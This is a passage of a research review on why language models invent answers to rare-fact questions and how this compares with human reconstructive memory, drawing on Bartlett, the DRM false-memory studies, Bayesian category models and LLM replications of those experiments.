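These models can evidently decline to answer, but just asking them for a short phrase makes them invent things much more often. A study that asks for brief answers may therefore record many fallback guesses that the same model would not make in an ordinary conversation.

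Whether models invented an answer also depended on the kind of fact. They readily placed a fictional building called Tedoso Hall in the United States and a fictional star in Scorpius. They were more likely to decline questions about someone's parents or a company's chief executive, or else they made up a name. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how models represent relations. For some relations, such as the country a landmark is in, a single linear formula approximately converts the model's representation of a subject into its representation of the answer. Such a formula gives a plausible output for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. The better a linear formula fitted a relation, the more often models invented answers (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84).

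A simpler explanation is that there are few countries and constellations, so it's easy to name a reasonable one. Lu and colleagues tested this with six sets of controls for the number and spread of possible answers. The effect of linearity remained significant with five of them, but not when they controlled for the effective number of answers alone (p = 0.09). With only 15 relations, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

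Of 13,960 answers about real subjects that didn't match the recorded ones, about 81% were at least the right type of thing, such as a real country for a question about a country. This doesn't show that the answers were typical, since Liechtenstein would count as well as the United States. Asked which company developed the "iISO flash shoe", a mount for attaching a flash to a camera, one model answered Nike, apparently cued by the word "shoe".

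The derivation covers typical answers, not famous ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested fame separately, with questions that offered two scientists as candidates. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one setting of Claude, the error rate was 17%, compared with 34% when the wrong candidate was not more famous. The paper concludes that the errors come from associations between people and particular fields, awards or institutions. However, models presumably have more stored about famous scientists, which would make those scientists easier to rule out and could mask a small preference for fame.

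Weaker models often repeat themselves instead of giving a typical answer. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked Pythia models to list 25 items for subjects such as Haru Tanemura, a manga artist who doesn't exist. About 15% of the items were invented in models with under a billion parameters, and over 30% in larger models, which repeated earlier items less often. None of the models declined to answer. This could explain why the small Llama model listed the same political science book eight times. It may have been copying what it had just written rather than drawing on an expectation about political science. Repetition within a list is therefore poor evidence of a learned prior, and separate questions are a better test.

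### Telling recall from a lucky fallback

Because a fallback answer is sometimes right, Saynova and colleagues' PrISM method considers accuracy but also checks whether the model completes the sentence with the right type of thing, whether the answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded, and whether a shortcut could explain the answer.

To collect clear cases of shortcuts, Saynova and colleagues generated names of people who don't exist and kept the stable answers that a single recognizable bias could explain, such as the sound of the name or the wording of the question. For exact recall, they required a real fact that the model got right, a subject popular enough that the model had probably memorized the fact, and no detectable shortcut. Only 191 facts met these criteria for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B. Stable answers without a shortcut are therefore scarce in these older models,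 although the researchers were looking for clean examples and didn't try to find every case of recall.

The model processed the groups differently. When Saynova and colleagues blocked the end of the sentence from drawing on the subject in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the answer fell by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork. Exact recall depended on middle-layer processing at the end of the subject's name, which earlier research had linked to stored facts. Shortcuts and guesswork relied more on late processing at the end of the sentence. A small classifier using such measurements could distinguish between exact recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

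Confidence may explain some of this difference. Exact recall usually came with higher probabilities, and the results changed when the researchers looked at high- and low-probability answers separately. The filters also miss some shortcuts, such as those based on names of things other than people.

The derivation suggests that shortcuts and guesswork could be the same fallback with different priors. If one city is much more likely than the rest, it will remain the top answer when the question is reworded, and PrISM will classify it as a shortcut. If many cities are about equally likely, a small change in wording will reorder them, and the answer will count as guesswork. The similar late processing fits this idea. But the 40% drop for guesswork means the subject still has some influence on those answers, so a few guesses may contain a faint memory.

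### How many errors, and in which direction

Kalai and colleagues give a well-known theoretical estimate of how often a model will have to guess. They consider facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, and define the singleton rate $sr$ as the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. The argument goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that the more things appear only once in a sample, the more likely the next sample is to contain something new. If 20% of the birthdays in a text belong to people it mentions once, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people it never mentions.

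A model can do little better than guess about those people. For $N$ training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability its error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20% and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million, because the third term shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate. Such a model could memorize every birthday it has seen, including the singletons, and still make errors on birthdays it hasn't seen.

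A miscalibrated model can have an error rate below the bound, for example by always declining to answer. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miao and Kearns, describes simulations with simple word-sequence models. The error rate rose roughly in a straight line from 0% to about 50% as the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%. It stayed below that share, which the theorem allows because miscalibration also rose. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened calibration and, in some cases, halved the error rate.

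The theorem limits how many errors a model can avoid, but it can't show whether those errors lean toward typical answers. Kalai and colleagues assume that every possible answer is equally likely to be true, so no answer is typical. Real birthplaces are unevenly distributed. If 12% of the players a model has never seen come from Chicago, always answering Chicago makes it wrong about 88% of them, and every error is the typical answer. Drawing answers at random from the true distribution makes it wrong more often, up to 98.6% of the time, but its errors don't lean toward the typical answer.

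## How does human memory change unusual details?

People who half remember something also have to combine a weak memory with a strong expectation. Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, ran the best-known experiments on this in the 1910s and published them in *Remembering* (1932). According to Wagoner's *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), Bartlett originally studied what he called conventionalization, the way a group turns foreign material into something familiar. He therefore looked for material that his English readers would find strange.

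His most famous choice was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. Two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals. Warriors arrive in a canoe and ask them to join a fight, and one man goes. During the battle he hears that he has been hit, but he feels nothing and decides that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

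In the method of repeated reproduction, people read the story twice, wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later, and wrote it down again after longer and longer intervals. One person did so ten years later. People left out more details as time passed, and many they kept became more familiar. "Hunting seals" turned into "fishing", and by the second attempt more than half of the readers had changed "canoes" to "boats". They often dropped one man's excuse that he had no arrows. Place names such as Egulac changed and then disappeared. Some readers explained the black thing as the dying man's breath, and at least one as his soul.

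Only some of these changes are mistakes. A canoe is a boat, so a reader who writes "boat" has lost some detail but is still correct. "Fishing" is a mistake, and it replaces the original detail with a more typical one, since most English people would expect two men at a river to be fishing.

In serial reproduction, each person read only the previous person's version, as in the game of Telephone. Wagoner reprints one chain's versions of the story's ending. The third person wrote that "a great black thing" flew out of the man's mouth, the fourth that his soul left it, the sixth only that his spirit fled, and the ninth only that he died. Another chain began with an Egyptian drawing of an owl and ended with a black cat, so the process can also replace one familiar thing with another.

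A less famous experiment by Bartlett comes closer to separating interference from fallback. He showed 20 people the faces of five military men and asked about them half an hour later, and again after a week or more. Some errors moved a detail, such as a pipe or a mustache, from one face to another. Others added a detail that none of the five faces had, such as a cap badge familiar from wartime. These added details, which must have come from general knowledge, were about twice as common. However, some of Bartlett's questions suggested details that the face did not have, which probably encouraged both kinds of error.

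### Did anyone count the changes?

Bartlett mostly printed whole reproductions and discussed them one by one. He said in his first chapter that the book would contain no statistics. Wagoner quotes two later psychologists, Walter Kintsch and Henry Roediger, who consider this a serious weakness, but he defends Bartlett, arguing that averages can hide how an individual remembers.

Without counts of how many changes made the story more ordinary and how many made it stranger or just different, though, nobody can say how strong the drift toward the ordinary was. Bartlett wrote that descriptions turned into their opposites, events changed places, and nearly every kind of variation seemed possible. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) also points out that he recorded several examples of impressively accurate recall. In one, the only reader out of 20 to remember the story's place names could still give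 them ten years later.

For decades, researchers tried and failed to reproduce the experiment's results. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (1992), Wheeler and Roediger traced much of the disagreement to the time between tests. When people took several tests close together, their recall of stories improved and they made very few errors.

In *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), Bergman and Roediger followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They tested people after 15 minutes and after a week, then retested as many as they could find after six months. People forgot more of the story as time passed, and distortions made up a growing share of what they wrote. That share can grow just because people remember fewer details correctly. If someone gives 20 correct details and 5 distorted ones, 20% are distorted. If they later give only 5 correct details and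 the same 5 distorted ones, 50% are distorted. But people also added new material at the long delays, which forgetting alone can't explain.

The serial method exaggerates what happens in one person's memory. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared the two methods and found more forgetting when material passed from person to person, and more distortion relative to what people got right. This is expected, because someone who has read only the previous version can't recover a detail it left out.

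### Remembering what was never there

Later experimenters measured the effect of expectation by leaving out something people would expect. In 1981, William Brewer and James Treyens had people spend a short time in a graduate student's office and then recall its contents. The office contained no books, but about 30% of people recalled seeing some, according to *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments* (Steyvers and Hemmer, 2012).

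Some of these people may have misperceived the room and then accurately remembered what they thought they had seen. Steyvers and Hemmer asked people viewing a photograph of the same office to list the objects in it. Three listed books, apparently because they mistook other objects for books.

Word lists produce even higher rates of false recall. In a procedure now called DRM, after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, people hear a list of words associated with "sleep", such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream*, but not "sleep" itself. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and McDermott read six lists of 12 words to 36 students, who wrote down what they remembered after each list and were told not to guess. Students wrote the missing word for 40% of the lists, about as often as they wrote words from the middle of the list. They wrote another word they hadn't heard for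 only 14% of the lists.

In a second experiment, 30 students heard lists of 15 words and recalled the missing word 55% of the time, compared with 47% for words that really were in the middle of the list. The students later said whether they remembered hearing each word or just knew it had been there. For lists they had recalled, they claimed to remember hearing the missing word in 72% of the cases where they recognized it, the same percentage as for words they had actually heard.

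These lists produce errors unusually often. For the first experiment, Roediger and McDermott chose most of their lists from those that had produced the most false recalls for Deese in 1959. Deese had tested 36 lists, and nobody falsely recalled the missing word from the one built around "butterfly". People falsely recalled a missing word more often when the words on its list brought it to mind more readily, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, also found large differences between lists.

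The missing word is therefore more like Tulsa than Chicago, because it comes from strong associations with the particular list. Roediger and McDermott suggest that people may think of "sleep" while listening and later confuse having thought of it with having heard it. They also consider a schema explanation, in which "sleep" is the theme that connects the listed words. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) report that recall of the words people heard falls with time, while false recall of the missing word tends to stay high or even rise.

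### How often is the expected thing missing?

Both procedures test memory only where the expected answer is wrong. Steyvers and Hemmer argue that this gives a misleading picture of memory in ordinary life, where most offices do contain books. They first asked one group of people what objects they would expect to see in kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets. They then showed other people photographs of ordinary places of each kind for 2 or 10 seconds and asked them to recall the objects in each photograph. About 90% of the objects people named were there. Errors made up 9% of responses naming highly expected objects and 18% of those naming unexpected ones.

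This doesn't contradict the office study, because the two percentages have different denominators. Suppose 95 of 100 offices contain books, and one visitor to each office tries to recall its contents. If 60% of visitors to offices with books recall books, and 30% of visitors to offices without books do too, there will be 57 correct reports and 1.5 false ones on average. Fewer than 3% of the reports of books will be wrong, even though a visitor to an office without books has a 30% chance of making the mistake.

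In Steyvers and Hemmer's own results, 19% of people recalled a tablecloth in a dining room that had none, about twice the overall error rate for expected objects. Expectations therefore make recall more accurate overall but cause errors about the exceptions. A study of rare facts resembles the office without books if it selects facts because they are unusual, but not if it selects them only because the subject is obscure. Facts about obscure subjects can still be typical, as with the many obscure basketball players who come from Chicago.

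### Why a biased memory can be more accurate

In 1991, Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan proposed a model in which this bias is a sensible way to use an imperfect memory. The estimate is a weighted average of the remembered value and the average for the category:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{trace} + (1-w) \times \text{category mean}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the category's members, and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the noise in memory. $w$ is the weight of the memory, as in the mixture for Kowalczyk's home town.

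Suppose the members of a category have an average size of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise in memory also has a standard deviation of 10. Then $w$ is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5, and a person who saw an item of size 70 will recall it as 60 on average. If the noise is only 5, $w$ is 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 and the average estimate is 66. A narrower category pulls estimates closer to the category average. With a standard deviation of 5 for the category and 10 for memory, $w$ falls to 0.2 and the average estimate for the same item is 54.

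The bias is worth having because it also reduces the effect of noise. In the first case, someone who relies on memory alone is right on average but has a typical error of 10 for every item (the square root of the average squared error). Someone who uses the formula halves the noise to 5 but adds a bias that grows with distance from the category mean:

| True size | Average estimate | Typical error, memory alone | Typical error, memory and category |
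|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 60 | 55 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 80 | 65 | 10 | 15.8 |

The formula reduces the typical error over the whole category from 10 to 7.1. If sizes follow a bell curve, it improves estimates for the roughly 92% of items within 17.3 of the mean and worsens them for the other 8%, the most unusual ones. A person who wants to be accurate overall should therefore accept being wrong about unusual things in a predictable direction.

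Huttenlocher and colleagues tested the model by asking people to reproduce the position of a dot in a circle. People mentally divided the circle into quarters and placed dots too close to the middle of their quarter. Averaging could explain this, but Sampaio and Wang (2018) describe an alternative in which people remember which quarter the dot was in and reject any position outside it. For a dot near the edge of its quarter, this removes errors that cross the edge but keeps errors toward the middle, so the average estimate moves inward without any pull from the middle. Under this alternative, estimates for dots well inside a quarter should hardly shift.

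### Large strawberries and unfamiliar shapes

People can usually place an object in more than one category. Hemmer and Steyvers (2009), in *A Bayesian Account of Reconstructive Memory*, give the example of a large strawberry, which is still small for a fruit. Knowledge of strawberries should make people remember it as smaller than it was, while knowledge of fruit should make them remember it as larger.

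In one experiment, 25 students saw pictures of fruits, vegetables and abstract blue shapes for two seconds each, and later used a slider to set each picture to its original size. In all three groups, students overestimated the size of small items relative to large ones. Knowledge about the particular object also mattered. When two fruits had appeared at the same size on the screen, students recalled the one that was small for its kind as larger than the one that was large for its kind. The shapes showed no such effect, which makes sense because people haven't learned a usual size for them.

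The pull toward the group average was also strongest for the shapes. For each unit increase in true size, the error shifted downward by 0.12 for fruits, 0.19 for vegetables and 0.42 for shapes. In the simple formula, this shift is $1-w$, so the weight on memory, $w$, would be roughly 0.88, 0.81 and 0.58, respectively.

That result is hard for the simple model to explain, because people should have only vague expectations about shapes, and vague expectations should pull memories less. Hemmer and Steyvers reply that people also form noisier memories of things they know little about. A revised model that links noise to prior knowledge reproduces the pattern, although they added the link after seeing the results and aimed only for a rough fit. If they are right, people have a weaker memory of an unfamiliar thing and only a general expectation to supplement it.

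People can misremember a size or position as a value between the true one and the typical one, such as recalling a 70 as a 60. City names like Alliance and Chicago have no intermediate value, so a weak memory for a name has to show up in how often people give the expected answer or how sure they are.

### When the unusual detail survives

Unusual things also attract attention, and people often remember them better than ordinary ones. Kathy Pezdek and colleagues demonstrated this in 1989 with an experiment modeled on the office study. They placed 16 objects, half of which didn't suit the room, in a graduate student's office or a preschool classroom. People recalled and recognized the unsuitable objects better. Brewer and Treyens, by contrast, had found that people recalled expected objects more often.

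Pezdek and colleagues blamed the small number of unexpected objects in the original office. Steyvers and Hemmer think that both experiments gave a partial picture because the researchers had arranged the rooms. When they showed people unaltered photographs, people were good at recalling objects found in all five photographs of a kind of room, such as a stove in a kitchen, and objects found in only one. They did worse with objects found in two to four. Some of the success with stoves must come from guessing, as Brewer and Treyens had warned about their own expected objects, but guessing can't explain why people recalled a small wooden sailboat in a kitchen.

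People probably remember unusual objects better because they recognize the general type of a scene very quickly and can then spend their time on what doesn't fit. Steyvers and Hemmer cite a 1978 experiment in which people looked longer at objects that did not belong. In the category formula, extra attention would mean less noise. If it cut the noise for the item of size 70 from 10 to 5, people would recall it as 66 instead of 60, which is still pulled toward the average but much less. This depends on people noticing at the time that something is unusual. A reader who doesn't know that a place name is rare for its region has no reason to give it extra attention.

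People can also remember an unusual object without remembering what was unusual about it. Lew and Howe, in *Out of place out of mind*, showed people ordinary objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. People were more likely to recall these objects than objects in expected places. But they were also more likely to put them back in the wrong place, moving the pan to somewhere like the stove. In a recognition test, they tended to mistake a picture of the pan on the stove for the one they had seen more often than a picture of it in a second odd place, such as on the floor.

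This experiment is probably the closest to the question of rare facts, because a fact also links two things. A person can forget that Kowalczyk was born in Alliance even when they remember Kowalczyk well and know that Alliance exists. Lew and Howe note that most earlier research tested memory for single items in rooms, stories and descriptions of people. That research generally found that people remembered items unrelated to the schema better and were less likely to recall them falsely, but this finding does not carry over to the links between items.

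Bartlett's results fit this division fairly well. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* page reproduces a version that one reader wrote after 20 hours. The canoe has become a boat, and the young man who refuses to go now gives "family ties" as his reason. The strangest image, "something black" coming out of the dying man's mouth, survives but appears at a different point. He now dies while telling his story, whereas in the original he had finished and fallen silent.

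### Choosing what to report

Measured accuracy also depends on whether people may leave things out. Koriat et al. (2000) distinguish counting the items a person recalls from checking how well the person's account matches what happened, and they trace the second approach to Bartlett. The students in Steyvers and Hemmer's experiment could stop whenever they liked. They named about 8 objects after seeing a photograph for 2 seconds and about 10 after 10 seconds, and roughly nine in ten were right in both cases. They seem to have stopped when they were no longer sure enough, which kept their accuracy steady.

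False memories tend to appear late in this process. When Roediger and McDermott's students wrote down a missing word, it was in the last fifth of their list 63% of the time and in the first fifth only 2% of the time. Demanding more answers would presumably increase the number of typical errors. But stopping early doesn't prevent errors that feel like memories, and students who had been told not to guess still wrote "sleep".

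### Facts without an episode

In all these experiments, people try to remember something they saw, heard or read on a particular occasion. Answering a general-knowledge question usually doesn't require remembering an occasion. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France can't remember learning it, so they have no event to check their answer against. People who have never learned a fact can only guess it from what they know about similar things.

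People are often good at this. Before the memory test, Hemmer and Steyvers asked 18 other students for the smallest, average and largest size of various fruits and vegetables. The students largely agreed, though less so about larger items, and put the items in a sensible order, with mushrooms smaller than bell peppers and bell peppers smaller than celery. Steyvers and Hemmer also mention research in which people accurately estimated someone's height from knowing whether the person was a man or a woman, just as a surname served as a cue for birthplaces.

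A person who knows even less relies on a broader category. Hemmer and Steyvers give the example of a chayote, a type of gourd. Someone who has cooked with chayotes can estimate its size from experience, while someone who can tell only that it is a vegetable has to use the usual size of vegetables. In the category formula, having no memory of an item is the same as unlimited noise, so $w$ is zero and the estimate is the category mean. The person then estimates 50 whether the item's size is 70 or 30.

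General knowledge can also support a weak memory of a specific fact. Steyvers and Hemmer describe a study in which older adults, who usually do worse than younger ones on memory tests, recalled the prices of common groceries just as well. Knowing roughly what milk costs narrows the possible answers. In another study, healthy people benefited from this kind of knowledge, but patients with amnesia whose general knowledge was impaired did not. The same knowledge would presumably hinder recall if a shop charged a very unusual price.

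Steyvers and Hemmer estimated how well people could score on a memory test using only general knowledge. They took lists of objects that people expected to see in scenes such as a kitchen or an office, and scored them as if those people had been recalling the photographs. The first object on each list was in the photograph 85% of the time. After 16 guesses, more than 55% of the objects were correct. Someone who saw only these scores might think the guessers had seen the photographs and forgotten some details.

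The guessers can be identified by the objects they miss. For example, nobody asked about kitchens mentioned a wooden sailboat. One of the street photographs shows a clothing store, and 18 people who could see it listed clothing. The ten most common answers from people asked only what they would expect in a street did not include clothing, but they did include trees, which are not in the photograph.

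## How far does the comparison between model recall and human memory hold?

Researchers have given language models many of the memory tests they use on people. In most of these tests, the prompt contains the material, so the model can consult a word list or picture while it answers, like a person with the page still open. When a question asks for a rare fact that isn't in the prompt, the model has to answer from its weights. Results from these tests may therefore not apply to how models recall rare facts.

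### Word lists in the prompt

One such test is DRM, in which people who hear words such as *bed* and *rest* often remember hearing "sleep". In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), de Langis, Park and colleagues gave it to six open models. The first message contained 12 word lists, and 168 further messages each asked whether a particular word had been on one of them. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. This is how often they wrongly accepted a word:

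| Model | Missing theme words, such as "sleep" | Other new words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

People accept the missing words about 70% of the time in this kind of test. The three large models almost never did. Among the small models, Gemma showed a clear DRM effect and Llama a slight one. Qwen2 7B showed none, because it accepted other new words just as often as the missing ones.

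Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found a slight effect in GPT-4.1, again with the lists in the prompt. GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of the missing words and 5% of other new words. They call this highly consistent with the human effect, but with eight lists, 11% is about one missing word per run. GPT-4.1 also recognized every word that was on a list, unlike people, who forget many of them. Two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, accepted no missing words.

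Another of their experiments tests links between things, which makes it more relevant to rare facts. GPT-4.1 read a long list pairing invented objects with invented locations, then had to say whether particular pairs had been on it. It accepted nearly all the real pairs, but it also accepted 17% of false pairs when each object and location had appeared in only one real pair, and 53% when each had appeared in 20. In a 1983 experiment with people, the same error rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs per item went from one to four. So a model can confuse which things belong together even when the correct pairs are in its prompt. Part of the problem was the length of the prompt, since false acceptances rose from 13% to 65% during the test.

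### Word lists as points in space

A very different result comes from embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search systems use them to find relevant documents. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, ran 24 DRM lists through one of these models. They counted a word as remembered if its similarity to the list was above a threshold set just high enough to exclude all unrelated words. Of the 24 missing words, 14 (58%) passed, close to the 55% they give for people.

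The match is less impressive than it looks. In Roediger and McDermott's experiments, students wrote down the missing word themselves 55% of the time. Judging whether a given word was on a list is a recognition test, so de Langis and colleagues' figure of 70% is a better comparison. In their follow-up paper, *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Barman, Starenky and colleagues also report that a second embedding model accepted only 21%. Their two papers give different thresholds, 0.82 and 0.864, for the same 58%. The authors have financial interests in Dynamis Labs, which publishes the project's code.

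The follow-up paper offers a proof that such errors are unavoidable in a certain kind of system. Suppose the score of a word is a linear function of its vector, and the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors for the listed words, give or take an error of at most $\delta$. If every listed word beats the threshold $\tau$ by at least $m$, any weighted average of their scores does too, so

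$$\text{score}(\text{sleep}) \ge \tau + m - \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is smaller than $m$, any threshold that accepts all the listed words by a margin of $m$ must also accept "sleep". Barman and colleagues report that $\delta$ was smaller than $m$ for all 24 lists. If the listed words had all passed by that margin, all 24 missing words would have passed too, but only 14 did. Presumably some of the listed words failed at the threshold they used, so the proof doesn't apply to those lists.

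The result also depends on how they scored similarity. They compared each test word with the average of the list's vectors, which keeps the theme of the list but loses the individual words. If they had compared it with each stored vector separately, a listed word would have matched its own vector exactly, while "sleep" would have had no exact match.

This is why the two kinds of result don't conflict. A language model with the list in its prompt can check whether "sleep" is there. When Barman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B this way, it accepted none of the words missing from the list. The embedding test can only measure whether "sleep" fits the list's theme, which it does. People are in between, because they have no copy of the list to check but remember more than its theme.

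When a model recalls a rare fact from its weights, it also has no copy to check, so in that respect its recall is more like the embedding test. None of these studies tested whether a model makes DRM errors under those conditions, which would require training it on the lists and questioning it later without them.

Barman and colleagues looked for interference in the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, using 14,267 factual questions. For each question, they counted the Wikipedia texts that were similar in meaning. The model's accuracy was 100% on questions with fewer than 50 similar texts, 26% on those with 50 to 200, and 11% on those with more than 1,000. They conclude that similar facts compete in the weights, which is possible, but the evidence is weak. The same model got 79% of Ni and colleagues' film questions wrong, so its perfect score on the first group suggests that the group had very few or very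 easy questions. Questions with many similar texts may also be hard for other reasons, such as having thousands of possible answers.

### Estimates pulled toward the middle

People's estimates of size and position drift toward the average of what they have seen. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models for the same tendency. The models had to estimate:

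- the position of a marker on a line
- the ratio of two line lengths
- the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path
- the duration of a conversation, from its transcript

In the first three tasks, the models received text, an image or both. The prompt contained everything, including the model's earlier answers. The true values came from overlapping low, middle and high ranges, so the same value could be near the top of one range and near the bottom of another.

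Many of the models' answers were too close to the middle of the current range, as people's are. The evidence for this bias was stronger with images than with text. With text, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect on the path task, so its answers had hardly any error in either direction.

Ma and colleagues compare the models with the weighted average that Huttenlocher and colleagues proposed for people. A pull toward the middle is weak evidence that a model weighs information this way, since any rule that moves answers toward a fixed number produces the same pattern. Ma and colleagues therefore tested whether the pull grew when such weighting would increase it, for instance when they blurred the image or showed the model more of its earlier trials. The more accurate models generally shifted in the expected direction.

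This is better evidence, though the score records only the direction of each shift, not its size. One of the five changes was to tell the model that the data were noisy and that it should "behave like a Bayesian observer", so a shift there may only show that the model followed instructions. When the prompt gave a misleading range for earlier values, the models' errors grew, which suggests that they rely on whatever numbers they are given.

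In these tasks the models misread input that was still available to them, whereas in most of the human experiments people had to remember something they could no longer see. The closest evidence about recall from the weights comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič, who found a similar pull in models' rough estimates. Ma and colleagues stress that their results describe behavior and don't show what happens inside a model.

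### Passing a message down the chain

Bartlett's method of serial reproduction, in which each person reproduces the previous person's version from memory, is now used to measure expectations. Suppose people remember a size as the average of what they saw and a category mean of 50. If the first person sees a size of 80, the successive versions will be 65, 57.5 and 53.75, and the fifth will be about 51. By then the answer depends almost entirely on the category mean.

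With names, a long chain can reveal the whole prior. If each person repeats the birthplace they were told 80% of the time, and otherwise draws one at random from their prior for basketball players, "Alliance" survives unchanged through 20 people in about 1% of chains ($0.8^{20}$). In the rest, the final answers follow the prior, so about 12% of them are Chicago.

This works only if people's answers vary at random. If everyone always gave their most probable answer, "Alliance" would survive forever with a memory this strong. With a memory below the 10.5% threshold worked out earlier, it would turn into "Chicago" at the first step in every chain. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines the difference between random and fixed choices in language models. It builds on *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), which used chains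 to measure what models expect of proportions and everyday quantities. Although the chains run through prompts, they reveal expectations stored in the weights.

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, applied the idea to whole sentences. They repeatedly hid a random word in a sentence and replaced it with a word sampled from BERT's probabilities. In one chain, "food was running short" became "time was running short" and then the stock phrase "time was running out".

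Over thousands of steps, though, BERT did not reduce everything to stock phrases. The frequency ranking of words in 5,000 sampled sentences correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in its training text, and at 0.83 for words that appeared more than ten times. The samples had slightly too many nouns and too few verbs and prepositions. This fits the earlier argument that the exaggeration comes mostly from always taking the top answer. However, these results cover only vocabulary and grammar, and BERT could match its training text on both while getting birthplaces wrong.

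People and models can also drift toward different patterns. Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, ran chains of seven-by-seven grids of red and white squares. Each person studied a grid for five seconds and reproduced it from memory. GPT-4 copied the grid from an image in its prompt, yet its grids changed more from step to step than people's did. The patterns that became common in GPT-4's chains were easier to put into words than those in the human chains. When every second step was a written description, the human patterns became much simpler, and GPT-4's changed less. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relies on language-like patterns even when it only has to copy a picture.

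### Notes that get worse with rewriting

The closest match to Bartlett's method may be the way some AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, keep rewriting their notes on what they have learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without notes. They gave it the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19 when using the notes. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

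On a wider set of 33 puzzles, tested ten times, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, managed their own notes over 400 steps. All four also declined after improving at first, though Claude still finished above its starting point.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang, Lin and colleagues changed what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

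| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the full records and write no notes | 76.6% |

As in Bartlett's chains, a mistake in one version carries over into the next. Hiding the old notes prevents this, and accuracy was 20 points higher than when notes were added with the old ones visible. The model still lost some information the first time it summarized anything, so keeping the full records worked best.

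Zhang, Lin and colleagues compare the loss of detail in an agent's rewritten notes to repeated retelling in Bartlett's work. In one common failure, a lesson lost the conditions under which it applied and so looked more general than it was, much as "canoe" turned into "boat". But when the agent saw only puzzles of one type, its notes became too specific and failed on slight variations. Rewriting therefore doesn't always push notes toward the general or typical. The notes are also text in the prompt, and the model's weights never change.

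### Where recall from the weights is alike and where it differs

Few of these studies test recall from the weights, so the comparison has to draw on other evidence. Models seem to combine weak traces with expectations, as people do. GPT-5 is better at choosing the answer to a reversed question than at producing it, and people also tend to find recognition easier than recall. Cao and colleagues found the opposite pattern for material in the prompt, where models recalled lists almost perfectly but made mistakes when judging whether they had seen something. This is a good reason not to use tests of memory for the prompt as a guide to memory in the weights.

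Extra effort also helps both people and models recall facts, which is why this report earlier compared thinking to finding a word on the tip of the tongue. Barman and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 7B was in a tip-of-the-tongue state 69% of the time, but they count any wrong answer of the right category as that state. A person in that state knows the word is missing, while a model may give the wrong word instead. They also warn against comparing model and human rates directly.

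A major difference is that people can often remember the occasion on which they learned something. They can ask themselves whether they really saw books in the office or only assumed so, although the human DRM experiments showed that this check is unreliable. A model answering from its weights has no comparable memory of reading a particular page. It is more like a person answering a general-knowledge question, so experiments on general knowledge are a better comparison than Bartlett's experiments with stories.

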